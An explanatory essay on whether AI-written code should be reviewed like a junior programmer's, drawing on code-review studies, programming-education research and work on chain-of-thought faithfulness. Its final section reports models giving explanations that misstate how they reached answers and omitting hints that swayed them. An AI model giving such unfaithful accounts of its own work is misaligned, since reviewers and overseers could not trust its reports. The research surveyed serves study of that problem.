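# Reviewing AI-written code as if a junior programmer had written it: where the comparison holds and where it fails

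## How a junior programmer's code is reviewed, and why AI is compared to a junior

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it is accepted. Most software companies and open-source projects do this in some form. Junior programmers, meaning those in their first programming job, also do much of their learning through review, since the reviewer is usually a more experienced colleague.

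Since 2023, large language models ("models" for short), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have written a growing share of the code that reaches reviewers. Many programmers made sense of this new kind of author by comparing it to a familiar one, the junior, and reviewing its code accordingly. The comparison is partly a call for caution, which hardly anyone disputes. But a reviewer who adopts it may also carry over inferences learned from years of reading juniors' code, for instance that a muddled explanation points to a mistake, or that a person who gets dates wrong in one place will get them wrong in another. These inferences are based on facts about people, and some may hold for models while others don't.

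### What happens in a code review

Google has published its code review procedure, which is stricter than most but follows the usual steps. To complete a task such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, the author edits a copy of the code and uploads a patch, which is the set of edits, with a description of what it does. (On many platforms the two together are called a pull request.) Automated tools run tests and flag common errors. One or more colleagues then read the patch and comment on particular lines. The author answers, revises and uploads again until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google also requires the owner of that part of the code base to agree that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language to approve the style. Patches from interns and team leaders alike need these three approvals, though one person often gives all three.

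Reviewers look for defects, places where the code fails to do what the task required, but they spend much of their time on other things. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. Google ranks catching errors below making sure that other engineers can understand the code. A good part of review is therefore conversation, in which the reviewer asks why the author wrote the code this way and learns about both the author and the code from the answer.

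Suppose a junior has to show customers their past orders, newest first. The shop stores each date as day/month/year text, and the junior sorts that text. The test passes because its three sample orders all fall in the same month. When the reviewer asks about the sort, the junior says that sorting the date column puts the dates in order. But the sort puts 30/11/2026 above the later date 01/12/2026, because it compares the days first and 30 is larger than 01. The reviewer can infer a lot from this exchange.

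- The junior knows how to sort a list, and believes that text order and date order are the same.
- Anywhere else the junior sorted dates, the same belief has probably caused the same defect, so the monthly sales report deserves a look.
- The junior checked that the code ran and did not go hunting for a case that would break it.
- The next patch that touches dates needs a slow reading. A patch to the page layout, where this junior has a good record, can have a quicker one. And in a month dates will probably be fine too, because the junior now knows.

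Almost all of this comes from what the reviewer knows about how people learn and make mistakes, rather than from the patch. Reviewers rely on such knowledge because they cannot read everything with equal care. Bosu (2015), in *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices and Associated Benefits*, surveyed developers from 36 open-source projects and from Microsoft. Reviewers formed impressions of authors through review, and these affected later reviews and decisions to work together. In open-source projects, where people seldom meet, a good reputation helped authors get quicker feedback and have their changes accepted. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) traces this trust to personal acquaintance, shared context and everyone knowing who contributed what.

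AI has already affected how reviewers judge their human colleagues. One developer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) is less confident, when reviewing code, that colleagues who rely heavily on AI know "what exactly their code is doing". This concern reflects a well-known rule of thumb that code its author cannot explain probably contains a defect.

### How a model comes to write code

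A model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, its developers feed it large amounts of text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI trained its early Codex models specifically on source code. Later developers mixed code with ordinary text because, according to Better Code, Better Science's *AI coding assistants*, code seemed to improve a model's performance on other tasks too. In the second stage, the model produces answers, some of which people rate. For code, a computer can run tests instead. Training then adjusts the numbers to favour the kind of output that scored well. Ordinary software around the model, described in tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, searches the code base, opens and edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again after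 a failure. It returns the results of each step to the model as text. Model and software together make a coding agent, which can start from a task description and end with a pull request. In ordinary use the numbers stay fixed. Whatever a programmer tells the agent during a session is part of the text the model processes, and it is lost when the session ends unless somebody has stored it in a file.

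### From "intern" to "junior"

A coding agent gives reviewers a patch and a description, as a colleague would, and will answer questions about the patch. The comparison with a beginner is older than coding agents. In May 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, on One Useful Thing, that readers had all just acquired free interns who were very fast, somewhat alien, and prone to lie to please the boss. Mollick was writing about office work in general and called the analogy very loose. Some of the advice already departed from it. For example, Mollick suggested asking for fifty slogans at a time, because an AI system, unlike a human intern, does not get discouraged.

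Programmers adopted the image. On a podcast in 2024, the developer Simon Willison compared AI to a "weird intern" that has memorised the documentation of every programming language, always believes it is right, and will redo the work as often as its boss likes without anyone having to feel guilty. *The Weird Intern*, on maxime.sh, reproduces the passage.

Mollick dropped the intern analogy in November 2024. He wrote that recent models were "likely much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder" (quoted in Willison 2024), and he thought the comparison led people to use them too narrowly. He suggested treating AI instead as an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations. Jakob Nielsen, a usability expert, similarly holds that the intern comparison suited the AI of early 2023 but has since become too limiting.

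Programmers mostly moved the label up a grade, to junior. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models were by then taking over tasks that teams used to give to juniors, such as boilerplate code, documentation and test cases. Willison summarises a scheme by Dan Shapiro that ranks the labels. A "coding intern" writes unimportant snippets under full review. A "junior developer" works alongside a human who still reads every line. At the next level, AI generates most of the code. In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, who compared AI to a junior who has read every textbook in the world but has never worked on this code base and retains only the last hour of instructions.

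Whether AI ranks as a junior is now in doubt. Yegor Bugayenko, in *Help the Agent to Feel* (2026), calls the coding agent a better programmer than he is but complains that its standards are lower than he would expect of a junior. Others place models closer to seniors. Martin Fowler's *Who is LLM?* (2025) collects several alternatives to the image of a trainee, among them Kent Beck's genie, which grants the wish in a way nobody wanted, and Beck's slot machine, which pays out at random. Fowler's own favourite is Uriah Heep, the fawning and malicious clerk in *David Copperfield*. Each image directs attention to a different failure, so someone who thinks of a genie will worry about the wording of the request, while someone who thinks of Heep will watch for flattery.

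### Böckeler's overconfident junior

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, has developed the junior comparison further than most. In *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023), she gave the assistant a persona, a donkey named Dusty: eager to help, stubborn, very well read but inexperienced, and unwilling to admit ignorance. Crnjanski's *Treat Your AI Assistant Like an Overconfident Junior Developer* reports a later, plainer version of her advice, in which the assistant is fast, capable and eager but overconfident, and trust in it should depend on the circumstances, as it would with a new team member.

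She argues that these traits predict the mistakes. Eagerness without experience produces quick fixes, and *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) lists several from her own sessions, where she almost always found something to fix. One agent ran into a memory error while building a program and raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much memory. Another set out to convert every component of a user interface at once, where an experienced developer would have finished converting one first. Agents also rebuilt components that already existed elsewhere in the code base. The remedies are the ones a good team leader would use with a keen beginner: breaking the work into small steps, keeping checkpoints to return to, testing thoroughly, and reading everything.

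She is not very lenient with her junior, however. If a suggestion does not help quickly, she writes, "I always assume the worst about the assistant". Dusty also cannot be blamed for an incident, because the humans who commit the code are responsible for it. And when she decides how far to rely on a particular suggestion, she hardly uses the persona. She asks whether she can quickly check that the code works, how reliable that check is, how serious an error would be, and whether the answer depends on very recent information. These questions concern the task and how to check it, and would apply equally to code copied from a website.

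### The objection of Kretz and Steinhagen

Matthias Kretz and Ralph Steinhagen, who write software for particle accelerators and detectors at a research centre in Darmstadt, argue in *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a “Junior Developer”* (2026) that the label does harm. Experienced people are patient with a new colleague and give them the benefit of the doubt. They trust the junior early and expect visible improvement in return. An AI system does not get better from one task to the next, so it can never meet that expectation. Kretz and Steinhagen connect this with Lee and See's 2004 analysis of automation, which found that operators who trust a mostly reliable system too much stop watching it, and that the rare failure then does more damage than it would have without the automation.

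Kretz and Steinhagen accept the comparison as a "partial analogy" but object to its use as a complete model of the relationship. They concede that models and juniors both produce work of varying quality, that the work of both benefits from review, and that both do better where the surrounding engineering is good. Some of the comparison's predictions therefore come true, which is why people keep using it. Their table lists where they think it fails.

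| | Human junior | AI coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Learns from each task and develops judgement over months | Keeps nothing between sessions; improves only through retraining |
| Basis of the work | Builds a causal understanding of the field through practice and feedback | Works from statistical associations; coherent output is no proof of understanding |
| Errors | Go with inexperience, and a reviewer can trace them | Include fluent, confident fabrications that are hard to predict |
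| Accountability | Answers to peers, institutions and professional norms | Has none; the human operator answers |
| Uncertainty | Signals doubt and asks for help when out of depth | Signals doubt inconsistently, and the signal is a poor guide to competence |

They add that a reviewer can ask a junior what the code was meant to achieve and will usually get an honest answer, but can only infer a model's objective from its behaviour.

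The evidence for some rows is stronger than for others. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for the first row. It reports interviews with 15 experienced engineers at a large technology company about juniors and AI agents. The engineers wanted the same things from both, mainly good code, respect for the team's standards and sound problem-solving. They also said that both tend to start work before understanding the wider problem, but they expected juniors to grow out of this and regarded it as a technical limitation in agents. The row on uncertainty is too favourable to juniors. The engineers described them as reluctant to ask for help, and one warned against disappearing "in a hole for three days". For the second row, Kretz and Steinhagen assert that models lack causal understanding but offer no experiment to show it.

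Kretz and Steinhagen also give no direct evidence that the word "junior" makes reviewers trust AI more. The little evidence that exists is mixed. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them do security-related programming tasks with an AI agent. Several called the AI a junior colleague, and one of them added, "I trust him, but not 100%". Those who thought this way were more likely to describe careful review and less likely to report accepting suggestions wholesale, which is the opposite of what Kretz and Steinhagen fear. During the tasks, however, nobody mentioned security in the first instruction to the agent, and only two developers caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. With so few people and no comparison group, the study cannot settle whether the label helps or harms, but it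 suggests that the label influences how developers talk about review more than how they do it.

Böckeler and her critics disagree less than their headlines suggest. She also warns against complacency. In *In-line assistance* (2023), she describes how a run of good suggestions leads programmers to trust the tool too much, and how constant small reviews tire them out. The two sides mainly disagree about how people respond to the word "junior". She expects them to check more, while Kretz and Steinhagen expect them to forgive more. Neither expectation helps a reviewer judge how much weight to give a particular sign in the code or its explanation.

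### When an analogy supports an inference

A reviewer can infer something about a junior's code from a sign such as a muddled answer or an earlier mistake because some cause links the sign to the code. The reviewer can apply the same inference to a model only if the same cause, or another with the same effect, is at work there. Juniors and models both submit patches, answer questions in fluent English and make mistakes, but these similarities don't justify the inference because they don't produce the link.

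A reviewer can reasonably expect the junior who has heard about date sorting not to repeat the mistake, because the junior remembers the comment and would rather not hear it twice. A model does not remember a review in its next session, and sometimes a correction does not last even within one session. Dong and colleagues interviewed an engineer who fixed bugs by hand, gave the agent another instruction, and got the old bug back. As a substitute for memory, some of the projects in the same study instruct their agent to write down what went wrong after every task in a file of lessons. The reviewer's expectation then depends on the file containing the lesson and the agent following it. Böckeler found that agents often do not follow such standing instructions, particularly late in a long session. The reviewer can still hope for improvement, but has to check the file and the next patch to see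 whether there is any.

Everybody in this dispute accepts that work of uneven quality benefits from review and tests, whether a junior or an AI wrote it. A test runs the code and compares the result with a stated expectation, so the outcome doesn't depend on what the author was thinking. A second reader helps by coming to the code without the author's perspective, which, as Google points out, even the best engineer cannot do with their own work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which rests on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that experienced programmers already plan and supervise the work of agents because they care about quality. In a study of code migration that *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises, developers expected the AI to make mistakes as a junior teammate would,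 and a robust set of tests was crucial to their trust in its output.

The inference also holds for senior programmers, and Google requires review of almost every change, whoever wrote it. Its success therefore doesn't depend on the author being junior, and it doesn't support the inferences that do depend on the author's mind.

Even this inference depends on a test or reader independent of the code's author. The test missed the date defect because the junior who wrote the sort had also picked the three sample orders. A model that writes both the code and the tests can miss defects in the same way, so before relying on a passing test, Böckeler asks who wrote it and whether she can judge it.

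## The rule that a failed explanation signals a defect, and how it fares with human learners

A reviewer who asks a junior programmer why a patch sorts dates as text and gets a muddled answer usually reads the patch again. The reviewer is applying the explanation rule, the rule of thumb that an author who cannot explain a piece of code has probably written a defect. Unlike a test, this rule depends on how closely the author's abilities to write, understand and explain code are linked.

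An explanation fails when the author has nothing to say, says something too vague to check, or says something false about the code. To catch a false explanation, the reviewer has to know the true one or work it out.

### The rule as an argument

Written out in full, the rule has four premises:

1. The author wrote the code from an understanding of it.
2. The explanation reports that understanding.
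3. A failed explanation therefore reveals a gap in the understanding.
4. Code written with such a gap is likelier to be defective than code written without one.

All four held for the junior who sorted dates as text, whose answer stated the very belief that had caused the defect.

The rule's premises do not always hold. A programmer who copied the sort from a website and adjusted it until it ran may explain it badly even though the code is fine, because the code never came from that programmer's understanding. Someone who is nervous or answering in a second language may understand the sort but describe it poorly. Some gaps in understanding are also harmless. Few programmers can say which sorting algorithm their language uses, but their lists are still sorted correctly.

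The four premises don't imply that code is sound if its author can explain it well, though people easily draw that conclusion from the explanation rule. An author who understands dates can still type the wrong column name. Authors also tend to describe the code they meant to write, so the description may be flawless even when the code has a defect. An author who misread the task may also give an accurate explanation of code that does the wrong job.

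### How much a warning sign is worth

Since gaps only make defects more likely, the rule will sometimes be wrong. It gives a false alarm when a programmer can't explain correct code, and it misses a defect when the programmer explains the faulty code well. To judge the rule, a reviewer needs to know how common each error is.

Suppose that 10 of 100 patches are defective, and that programmers fail to explain 6 of the 10 defective patches they wrote and 18 of the 90 correct ones. Explanations then fail for 60% of the defective patches and 20% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 3 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that failed explanations were equally common with good and bad code, so they would not help the reviewer tell the two apart.

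A ratio of 3 does not make a defect probable. The reviewer hears 24 failed explanations, and only 6 of them, or 25%, come with a defect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general relation:

odds of a defect after the sign = odds of a defect before the sign × likelihood ratio

Before the reviewer saw the sign, the odds of a defect were 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is the same as 6 to 18. How worried the reviewer should be therefore depends on both the strength of the sign and how common defects were to begin with. It is easy to forget how common defects were when an author is floundering.

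In the same example, a good explanation is weak evidence that a patch is sound. Of the 76 patches with good explanations, 4 are defective, about 5% compared with 10% overall. A reviewer who took a good explanation as proof would let 4 of the 10 defects through.

### Naur's programmers and their theories

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic argument that programmers work from an understanding they can report. Peter Naur held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world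 and why it is written as it is, and can see how to change the program when the demands on it change.

Naur based this on experience with large systems. In one case, a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes and the first group's advice, but several of their main proposals ignored facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure useless. In Naur's other case, the people who installed and repaired a monitoring system of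 some 200,000 lines relied almost entirely on their own knowledge of it and the annotated code to find faults. They could not think of any further documentation that would help.

If Naur is right, authors who have the theory can answer a reviewer's questions, so those who can't are missing some of it. This is good support for the premises linking code to understanding and understanding to explanation. But Naur also thought that nobody could put a theory fully into words, just as nobody can state the criteria by which they recognise a face or the taste of a wine. He held that the justification of a design ultimately rests on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge. An experienced programmer may therefore make the right choice but be unable to defend it, leading the reviewer to suspect a defect that isn't there.

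Naur gives weaker support for the remaining premise, that gaps in understanding lead to defects. He pointed out that there are usually many correct ways to make a change. Some fit the theory of the program, and others are patches that spoil it. He objected to the second group's proposals because they would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, but he did not say they would have produced wrong results. On his account, a gap in understanding leads first to code that is hard to change later. A reviewer should care about that too, but it is not the same as a defect.

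### Explaining, tracing and writing in novices

Naur had anecdotes about experienced professionals, but the measurements come from novices. Education researchers have tested them for decades on three skills: writing code, explaining what a given piece of code is for, and tracing it, or working out by hand what it does when it runs.

Lister, Fidge and Teague, in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, analysed the exam papers of 146 students at the end of a first course, all of whom had done well on some easier questions. The students explained the purpose of four short functions, one of which removed the negative numbers from a list. They also wrote a program to find the items that occur exactly twice in a list. Of the students who explained all four functions well, 70% wrote a program with at most minor bugs. The figure was 55% for those with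 three good explanations and 33% for those with two. Only one of the five students with no good explanations wrote such a program.

People who are good at explaining code therefore tend to be good at writing it. But 30% of the best explainers wrote poor code, which counts against the converse rule that a good explanation signals sound code. The students were also explaining functions that their teachers had written. The result does not show that when a person is confused about a piece of code, that code is faulty.

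How often the rule raises false alarms depends partly on whether people learn to explain code before they can write it. If they do, an author who can't explain a program probably wasn't ready to write it. But if writing comes first, the rule will wrongly flag many authors who can produce correct code and not yet explain it. A 2008 study of 38 students by Mike Lopez and colleagues suggested that explaining and tracing come before writing. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with more than 600 students in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*. They again found the skills correlated, but the 2008 ordering was not among those that fitted best, and they concluded that correlations could not settle the order.

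Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2024) therefore used a directional measure in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*. For each pair of skills, they divided the number of students expected to have the first without the second, if the two were unrelated, by the number who actually did. If many students can write code without being able to explain it, but few can explain it without being able to write it, writing probably comes first. Tracing came before both writing and explaining. Writing came before explaining when the researchers counted students as having a skill if they scored above the mean, but the two had no clear order when the cut-off was the median.

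The exams may have tilted this result, because students could retry the writing questions after instant feedback but had only one attempt at each explanation. Still, the result does not support the assumption that anyone who can write a program can explain it. Pradhan Newar and colleagues also regard a wrong answer to an open question as a much noisier signal than a right one, and the explanation rule relies on wrong answers. Nobody guesses a right answer to such a question, but a wrong one may come from either ignorance or a slip.

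### Asking students about their own programs

Testing the rule properly means asking authors about code they wrote themselves. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, proposed that systems that test students' programs should also generate questions about them. The researchers had seen students submit working code without understanding it. Some had copied it from a textbook, a forum or another student. Others had adjusted an example until it happened to run, or had followed hints from teaching assistants and automatic feedback to the right solution. In all these cases the code works even though the premise that the author wrote from understanding is false.

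In a first trial, in an online JavaScript course for working adults in Finland, about a third of the students struggled to explain code they had written themselves (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021, *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*). One exercise was to write a function that joins the name of a musical note to its pitch number, so that G and 4 give "G4". Of the 82 students who then answered questions about it, 95% could name the function's two parameters (its inputs), but 33% could not say where their values came from when they tested the function, and 28% could not explain how returning a value differs from printing it. In another exercise, the program had to count down to several rocket launches, using one loop inside another. A common mistake was to say that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", when the student's own program printed it outside that loop.

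Some answers may have been wrong only because of the student's English. The course was in English, many students were not native speakers, and the researchers often could not tell whether a student's thinking or wording was at fault. One student wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed", which is false but close to the true claim that the rest of the program cannot use it.

Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. Engineering students in a second programming course at Aalto University had to write a function that asks for daily rainfall figures and averages them, ignoring negative numbers and anything that is not a number. They could submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they saw where their output differed from what was expected. A program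 then generated two or three questions from each student's own code. The researchers kept the questions simple, expecting anyone who had understood the program while writing it to get them right. Of the 291 students, 79 (27%) got at least one wrong, although all but 13 had a final program that passed every test.

### Working out the likelihood ratio

One question in the rainfall exercise was about execution flow, the order in which a computer carries out the lines of a program. Python, the language of the course, lets a programmer put a risky instruction, such as turning the user's typing into a number, in a "try" block. If the instruction fails because the user typed letters, the computer jumps to an "except" block that handles the problem. Students had to identify the line from which the computer could make this jump. The right answer was usually the line that did the conversion. Most of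 those who got it wrong chose the line that opens the try block, which was often one line too early.

Only students whose programs had a try block received this question. Lehtinen and colleagues report the number of wrong answers and the success rate of the students with failing programs, which are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program failed a test | 3 | 5 | 8 |
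| Program passed all tests | 33 | 202 | 235 |
| Total | 36 | 207 | 243 |

Among students with failing programs, 3 of 8 (37.5%) answered wrongly, compared with 33 of 235 (14%) among students with working programs. If these figures are typical, a wrong answer is some evidence of a defect, because students with failing programs were about 2.7 times as likely to give one. But a reviewer who treated every wrong answer as a sign of a defect would have flagged 36 programs, of which only 3 were failing, and missed the other 5 failing programs.

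These counts are very small. If one of the three students had ticked a different box, the ratio would have been 1.8, and one more wrong answer in that group would have made it 3.6. Even if the answers were unrelated to the quality of the code, at least 3 of the 8 would have answered wrongly by chance about one time in ten.

The same calculation works for the 2021 trial's question about where the parameter values came from. Of the 11 students whose programs failed, 8 answered it wrongly, compared with 19 of the 71 whose programs worked. The percentages that Lister and colleagues reported for their exam also give approximate numbers, if two or fewer good explanations count as a failure and poor code counts as the defect.

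| | Bad code among all students | Bad code among those who failed to explain | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall program, execution flow (2023) | 8 of 243 (3%) | 3 of 36 (8%) | 2.7 |
| Note function, source of the values (2021) | 11 of 82 (13%) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 2.7 |
| Exam, explaining the teachers' code | about 68 of 146 (47%) | about 30 of 43 (70%) | 2.6 |

A failed explanation is about equally strong evidence of bad code in all three rows, yet the chance of bad code after one ranges from 8% to 70%. Almost all of that difference comes from how common bad code was beforehand. After a failed explanation, a student's code is probably bad if half the class writes poor code, but probably fine if nearly every program works.

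The agreement between the ratios is partly luck, because other questions in the same studies produced very different ones. In 2021 only four students could not name their function's parameters, and three of them had failing programs, which makes the ratio about 19. In 2023 students answered a similar question by picking out the variable names in their program. All 13 students with failing programs got it right and 42 of the others got it wrong, so the ratio is 0. A reviewer can reasonably conclude from these studies that failed explanations and bad code tend to occur together in novices, but should not rely on any particular figure.

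One reason for the low rate of failing programs in 2023 is that students could keep submitting. A student with a wrong idea about except blocks could see that the program crashed when given letters, move a line, and try again until it stopped crashing. The feedback helped the student fix the program but may not have corrected the wrong idea. Code that reaches a reviewer at work has usually been through a similar process.

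However, a program can pass four tests and still contain a defect. The researchers did not look for defects that the tests missed, which are the ones a reviewer most wants to find, so the true number among those 36 students may be higher than 3. Some evidence also suggests that defects make code harder to explain, whoever wrote it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), beginners were asked to predict the output of AI-written functions. They did significantly worse when the function was faulty, often because they gave the output a correct version would have produced.

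### What a failed explanation reveals about a person

Wrong answers were a better guide to how students did later. In the 2021 trial, Lehtinen and colleagues compared only the students whose note function had passed its tests. Over the next four chapters of the course, those who had explained their function correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points, compared with 50% for those who had got at least one question wrong. The second group also attempted far fewer of the exercises in the last part of the course. The explanations therefore gave information about these students that the tests on their programs had not. In the rocket exercise, the differences were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

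The rainfall exercise gave a similar result. Students who got the execution-flow question wrong finished with a median of about 4,200 course points, compared with about 5,400 for those who got it right. A question about the purpose of a line also separated stronger from weaker students, though only ten people got it wrong. The question about variable names did not. Lehtinen and colleagues suggest that a weak grasp of how code runs and what it is for hinders further learning, while a weak grasp of terminology does less harm. They did not interview the students, however, and some wrong answers may have come from carelessness or from having copied the program.

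*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) compared students' explanations of their programs with both the quality of the code and the students' academic records. An AI system examined 247 students in an operating systems course on programs they had submitted. Each student typed answers to three questions about particular lines, in a session of about 16 minutes. One model graded the answers without direct access to the code, and another graded the quality of the code without access to the answers. On the exercise chosen in advance for the main analysis, the correlation between the two grades was −0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the explanation grade and the student's average across the degree was 0.42. On the two exercises that also had automatic tests, the explanation grade was also unrelated to the test scores.

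This is weaker evidence against the explanation rule than it looks. Half or more of the students had perfect test scores, so there was hardly any bad code for a poor explanation to predict. Students could also use AI assistants, and those who did may not have relied on their own understanding to write their programs. The grading model wrongly took points off the code in 148 of 216 submissions because of an error in a file the teachers had supplied, although correcting this left the correlation at zero. No human examiner checked the explanation grades, and students who typed more got higher ones. But the link between explanation grades and degree average remained when the researchers allowed for length, and it appeared on all three exercises.

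In people, then, a failed explanation is better evidence about the author's knowledge than about the code at hand. Tests, colleagues, copied examples and luck can all improve code without teaching its author anything. The author's knowledge changes more slowly and also affects the next program. This evidence comes from novices doing short exercises. The ratio may be higher for juniors, whose patches to a large system offer more places for a misunderstanding to do damage that no test would catch, but none of these studies measured that.

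If a junior gives a muddled explanation of a patch that has passed good tests, the explanation alone is a poor reason to reject the patch, though it justifies a second look at the lines in question. It is a better reason to explain the point to the junior and to check other places where the same gap in understanding would matter. A student who is wrong about when the computer jumps to an except block may have a rainfall program that works perfectly, but may get into trouble with the next program, which has to recover from a missing file.

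## Whether a model's explanation reports how it wrote the code

The first two premises of the explanation rule are that the author wrote the code from an understanding of it and that the explanation reports that understanding. Both held for the junior who sorted dates as text. Researchers can test them more directly on a model than on a person, because they can rerun the model on altered input and inspect the numbers it computes along the way.

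### Explanations before the code, after it, and in a new session

A coding agent usually works through the task and possible fixes in a chain of thought before it writes any code. It then describes the change in a pull request and can answer questions about it in the same session. Days later, a reviewer may ask the same model about the code in a new session. People call all of these texts explanations, but the model has different information when it writes each one.

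A model writes one token at a time, and for each one it computes a large set of temporary numbers, called activations or hidden states. Each new token can depend on the activations of every earlier token in the session. Some trace of how the model arrived at the code may therefore still be available when it explains the code in the same session, but not in a new one.

| Explanation | What the model can draw on | What limits it |
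|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, before the code | The task, the files read so far, and the activations for that text | The code does not exist yet, and something the model never writes down may still influence it |
| Account later in the same session | All of this, plus the chain of thought, the test results and the finished code, if the software has kept them | The model can read a plausible reason off the finished code and justify whatever the code does |
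| Account in a new session | The code and any notes or files supplied with it | Nothing remains of the process that produced the code |

In a new session, the model reads its own code as a programmer who hadn't written it would. Its explanation may still be excellent, since it's possible to explain code well without having written it.

### True explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is true if it describes the code correctly. It is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to write the code. Take a function for the shop's order page:

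```python
def newest_first(orders):
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.number, reverse=True)
```

The function sorts orders by order number, highest first. The model's explanation is that later orders have higher numbers, so this puts the newest first.

If the shop numbers its orders as they arrive, the explanation is true. It is still not faithful if the model sorted by order number only because a neighbouring function sorts packing slips that way, and would have done so whatever the numbers meant. Now suppose the shop gives out random order numbers so that competitors cannot count its sales, and the model relied on the numbers rising over time. The explanation is then faithful, because that assumption produced the code, but it is false, and the newest order may appear anywhere in the list.

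A faithful explanation is very useful to a reviewer even when it is false, because the reviewer can spot the mistaken assumption and look for other places where it would do harm. A true but unfaithful explanation still helps the reviewer understand the code, but the reviewer can't tell from it that the model will copy neighbouring code again in a shop where the numbers are random.

Researchers cannot look up what led a model to its output, so they define faithfulness through tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, changes the factors given as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For example, a model that picked a column because its order numbers rise should pick another when told in the prompt that the numbers are random.

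In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

- It is sufficient if someone who has read it can predict the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures the remaining uncertainty.
- It is complete if the prompt tells that reader almost nothing more about the answer: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that P adds about A once C is known.
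- It is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

The reasoning given for the copied sort fails on completeness because it omits the neighbouring function, which was in the prompt and shaped the code. A chain of thought that fits the code perfectly but had no influence on it fails on necessity.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of a model explaining its answer with a valid method that it had not used. The researchers looked for patterns in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that matched recognisable concepts, and traced how these patterns affected each other and the output. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook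 method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic in a single step. Something similar may happen with code. Training text includes many comments and tutorials in which programmers justify their choices, but a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on whether the model reached its code in the way those texts describe.

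In the same work, the model explained itself more accurately when it had to find the square root of 0.64. Its chain of thought was faithful, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, among its activations. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to steps that would lead to it.

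These cases also bear on the assumption that the author understood what they wrote. Kretz and Steinhagen assert that models work from statistical associations and lack causal understanding. But when Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a representation of Texas leading to one of Austin. When they replaced Texas with California inside the model, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was using the state to find the capital rather than reciting a memorised answer. For the cosine, it apparently took no such intermediate step. A model's output may come from something like understanding in one case and from a guess in the next, and its explanation can sound equally confident in both.

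The addition case also has a partial human parallel in Naur's view that programmers know more than they can put into words, but the model described a method it hadn't used.

This kind of tracing cannot yet determine why an agent wrote a particular patch. In 2025 it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

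A cruder test works on thousands of answers at a time. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

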